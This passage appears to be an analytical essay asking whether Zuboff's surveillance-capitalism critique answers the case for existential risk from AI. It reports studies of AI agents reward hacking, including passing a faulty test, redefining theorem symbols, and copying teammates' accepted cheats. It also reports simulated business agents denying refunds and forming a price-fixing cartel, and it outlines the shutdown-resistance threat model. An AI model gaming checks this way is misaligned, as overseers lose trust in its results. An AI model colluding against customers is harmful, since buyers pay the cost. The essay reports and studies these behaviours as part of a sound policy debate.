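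This is a problem for Zuboff's theory, which ties a company's power to steer people to how much it knows about them. Here the power to persuade came mostly from the model and its training, and the researchers could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. A government or political campaign could do the same without advertisements or any record of its audience's behaviour. In this case, at least, the danger seems to come more from AI than from surveillance capitalism.

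The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts it had no reliable advantage over people. The British study was about 85 times as large, so its result deserves more weight, but neither team had the years of records that Meta and Google have of what a person reads, buys and searches for. Zuboff's defenders can reasonably say that nobody outside the companies has tested personalisation based on such records.

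They can also say that steering people needn't involve argument. Pokémon Go could draw players to a café by putting something they wanted near the door, without persuading them that the café was good. And a company can get very rich by slightly raising the chance of a click, so Doctorow can be right that there is no mind control while Zuboff is right that companies have a strong incentive to keep increasing their influence. Lucas doubts that they would try to make sales certain. People have limited money to spend, so a guaranteed sale for one advertiser is a lost sale for another, and past some point better prediction costs more than it earns.

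Doctorow attributes the companies' power to monopoly. In the summary of his essay reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), he says that if a dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because it is dominant, with no mind control involved. The same worry applies to a chatbot that a billion people consult. He wants to break up the big companies, but Zuboff objects that this might only replace two surveillance capitalists with ten. When Doctorow's essay appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier declined to choose between the two diagnoses, writing "I think it's both" in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). The short history of the AI industry so far fits his view. OpenAI was the most serious challenger Google had faced in years, and it responded to competition by copying Google's advertising business. But competition also produced Anthropic, which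 gives people who dislike advertisements in their chatbot an alternative.

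## Does the argument answer the case for existential risk?

Zuboff's argument does not answer the case for existential risk by itself. It helps explain why companies might build dangerous AI in a hurry. It is much less useful for judging whether a capable machine could be dangerous no matter who owned it, which is what most people who warn about extinction worry about.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes by which AI might cause human extinction. In the first, people use AI to make something like an engineered pathogen, by accident or on purpose. In the second, which is more prominent in the literature, a system may pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, because it is difficult to specify exactly what we want it to do. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more resources, so it has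 a reason to resist being switched off. If it is also far better than people at planning and persuasion, they may be unable to stop it. Every step is open to dispute, but none depends on advertising or profit.

Zuboff does not seem to have answered this case in public. Her remarks on AI since 2023 are about law, ownership and stolen data. *Shoshana Zuboff on why Big Tech is the biggest threat to democracy* (Hayward, 2021), a profile in the *New Statesman*, is about the survival of democracy, which Zuboff compares to a child's rolling hoop that falls over if people stop running beside it. The line under the headline describes her as believing that the technology companies' "expanding empire" poses "an existential risk", but that phrase is the magazine's.

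### Who uses the argument

Other people use similar reasoning against extinction warnings, mostly without citing Zuboff. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, uses the language closest to Zuboff's. Accepting the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize in 2024, Whittaker called the AI craze "a result of a toxic surveillance business model" rather than of new science. The magazine HOLO quotes the speech and adds the term "surveillance capitalism" in its own words. The passage it quotes does not name Zuboff.

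Whittaker raises a separate objection to extinction arguments. In remarks collected in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she complains that some of them imply waiting until "the people who are most privileged now" are in danger before taking a risk seriously. Her complaint about whose suffering gets attention is fair, but extinction would kill low-wage workers too. We also can't infer much about what a technology can do from the business model that paid for it.

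In May 2023 the economic historian Robert Skidelsky wrote for Project Syndicate that state intelligence agencies and surveillance capitalism were converging, and that this showed how AI threatens democracy. The article opens with Zuboff's term but not her name. His concern is close to the "fusion scenario" she described two years later, and it has little bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

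Cory Doctorow comes closest to saying "the problem is not AI", although he once wrote a long essay against Zuboff's theory. In June 2026 he said in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* that what matters is "who it's being used for and who it's being used against". Asked about machines and war, he said "the problem is the nukes", not AI being in charge of them. As a child he had feared that a launch system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles, and a system needs no intelligence to make that mistake. He opposes a moratorium on AI and would rather prosecute people who bomb hospitals, whether or not a machine picked the target. At Harvard that autumn, he warned that excitement about AI's potential, for good or ill, may miss the real risks (Larkin, 2026, *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*).

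Doctorow's answer works for nuclear weapons because they already exist and are terrible without AI. It works less well when AI helps create the weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known chemical weapon.

These critics make three claims, often at once, and the evidence for each is quite different. They say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, that the companies' incentives cause the danger, and that machines have no aims except their owners'.

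### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of leading AI companies and many AI scientists signed it. A week later, Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, compared the executives who signed to the Wizard of Oz, who tells his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. She noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently suggested that European regulation might drive his company out of Europe. That regulation dealt with present concerns such as privacy and copyright. Burrell's Wizard of Oz comparison resembles Zuboff's image of the puppet master, though she doesn't cite Zuboff.

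In 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in AI development days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and Scientific American reported that sceptics still saw such announcements as business strategy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors.

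The best test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

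The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second, the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

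This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about legislators, editors and funders, whose attention Burrell was writing about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, draws the same distinction. Swoboda and colleagues offer a few political examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, and a few examples can't establish how lawmakers spent their time. Still, the examples suggest that extinction warnings, if they were meant to distract politicians from present-day problems, were not very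 effective.

Extinction warnings could be true even if they drew attention away from biased software. That distraction would be a reason to change how people talk about the risk, but it would not be evidence about its size.

Bruce Schneier's views show how different these two questions can be. He signed the 2023 statement, but when newspapers reported it as a warning of extinction, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed that risk. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. That October, he and Nathan Sanders argued in an essay, titled *AI Risks* on his site, that the debate was partly a contest over power. They warned against letting visions of apocalypse crowd out urgent problems,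 but added that a civilisation should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time. A year later, he sat on a panel with Zuboff at Harvard.

### Do the companies' incentives cause the danger?

Many people who fear extinction from AI agree with the companies' other critics about incentives. For example, in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the best-known extinction warning, ran an issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* under the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public".

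Some insiders say the same. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In July, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described companies weakening their commitments and taking military work they had once broadly prohibited.

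OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested slowing down together. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Anthropic proposed a temporary halt to the most advanced work, on condition that no competitor used the halt to get ahead. Few people expect that condition to be met soon. Each company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still continue its own work, because it would lose customers and investors if it stopped alone.

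This is a problem of competition, though, and only loosely one of surveillance capitalism. Zuboff describes a pressure to collect behavioural data, but Anthropic is in the race and sells no advertising. Governments can also race without a profit motive, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. If incentives are driving the danger, there is good reason to change them, but little reason to think that ending the trade in behavioural predictions would be enough.

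Incentives can also explain only so much. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, so the remedy is to correct those failings. They reply that this claim is trivially true, because its defenders can always trace an accident back to somebody's mistake. Someone still has to study how AI goes wrong to know which mistakes matter. The same applies to blaming the profit motive, since even a careful company with no interest in profit would need to know which mistakes to avoid.

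### Can a machine have aims its owner did not choose?

Zuboff's puppet image was about who is responsible for surveillance. People who use it against extinction warnings turn it into a claim about how machines behave, and there is now a lot of evidence against that claim.

Developers train a modern AI model partly by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The measure is never quite the same as what they want, and a model can get a good score by exploiting the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a program might recognise the test it is being given and print the expected answer without doing the calculation.

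Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave them programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

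Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

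When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

It is hard to find a puppet master here, because the models were told to do honest work and the companies that made them gain nothing from code that only appears to work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar behaviour. An agent working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols until an unproved statement became trivially true. Other agents found the trick in a shared library, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about extinction, includes a test in which reward hacking occurred 80% of the time.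 Adding a request to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended raised this to 95%.

None of this is close to an AI with the goal of taking over. Vaid's results are also mixed on whether the cheating lasts. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% versus 32%). But when the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. The experiments support the step in the extinction case where a system's goal differs from its owner's. They provide much less evidence on whether such a system would resist being switched off, or could succeed.

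Zuboff's defenders can reply that commercial pressure shapes training too. Managers decide how carefully to check the tests, how long to spend on safety and when to release a model. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain why Claude behaved differently, so a company's choices matter.

An experiment at Harvard Business School supports this reply. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes how Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung had 20 AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and instructions to maximise profit. They told the models neither to break rules nor to follow them. The models invented policies to avoid giving refunds and agreed prices with their rivals, and three of them formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. Some also stopped considering refund requests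 because the simulation charged them for the computing this required.

That looks a lot like a small-scale case of Zuboff's theory, since the harm came from the owner's goal. But the models found the methods on their own. If a public health agency told its AI agents to maximise recorded vaccinations, they might invent patients. Taking away the profit motive would remove some bad goals, but people would still have to say precisely what they wanted.

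Schneier and Sanders cite the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. The standard example is an imagined machine that is told to make paper clips and uses up the whole world to do it, which Chiang sees as a caricature of a start-up's business plan. The comparison is good, but it hardly makes the machine less worrying. If companies, which consist of people and have to obey laws, can pursue a narrow goal until it hurts everyone else, a more capable system might do the same, and a court could not fine or imprison it.

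### What would abolition prevent?

Zuboff proposes abolishing the secret collection of behavioural data. A ban would probably help most against permanent tyranny, which the philosopher Toby Ord counts as an existential risk alongside extinction. A government that can watch everyone and predict what they will do is hard to remove, and it would be weaker if companies had not already collected the data. The ban would also have to cover the state, or officials could gather the data themselves.

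Abolition might also reduce some risks of extinction indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways existing AI could worsen dangers from other sources. For instance, if social media feeds spread whatever keeps people clicking, a government may find it harder to persuade the public to take precautions in a severe pandemic. No one knows how much difference this makes to the chance of extinction.

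Zuboff's ban would do little to prevent the main extinction scenario. Vaid's agents needed only programming problems and a faulty test, not anyone's browsing history. A company could train a powerful model on licensed books, public code and mathematics without breaking the ban, and the model might still pursue the wrong goal or help someone design a pathogen. The ban would hurt Google and Meta, which fund much of their AI research from advertising. That could slow the AI race, but it could also push both companies to depend more on selling AI.

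Schneier and Sanders would instead strengthen the rules that limit corporate power and create a publicly directed AI project to compete with the companies. Doctorow wants to break up monopolies. The most direct proposal is an open letter of October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that the letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable.

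| Remedy | Effect on tyranny through personal data | Effect on AI with goals nobody chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abolish secret data-taking | Large, if it binds governments too | Small and indirect |
| Limit corporate power and build public AI | Moderate, but depends on who controls the public system | Less commercial pressure, same technical problem |
| Break up monopolies | Moderate | Unclear, since more competitors could mean a faster race |
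| Ban superintelligence until it is safe | Small, because existing AI is enough for surveillance | Large, if governments can enforce it |

A parliament could both restrict surveillance capitalism and ban superintelligence. Thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of how social media companies compete for attention, signed the letter on superintelligence. When technology executives call their products inevitable, Zuboff replies that companies chose to build them and democracies can forbid them, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence need people to believe the same thing.
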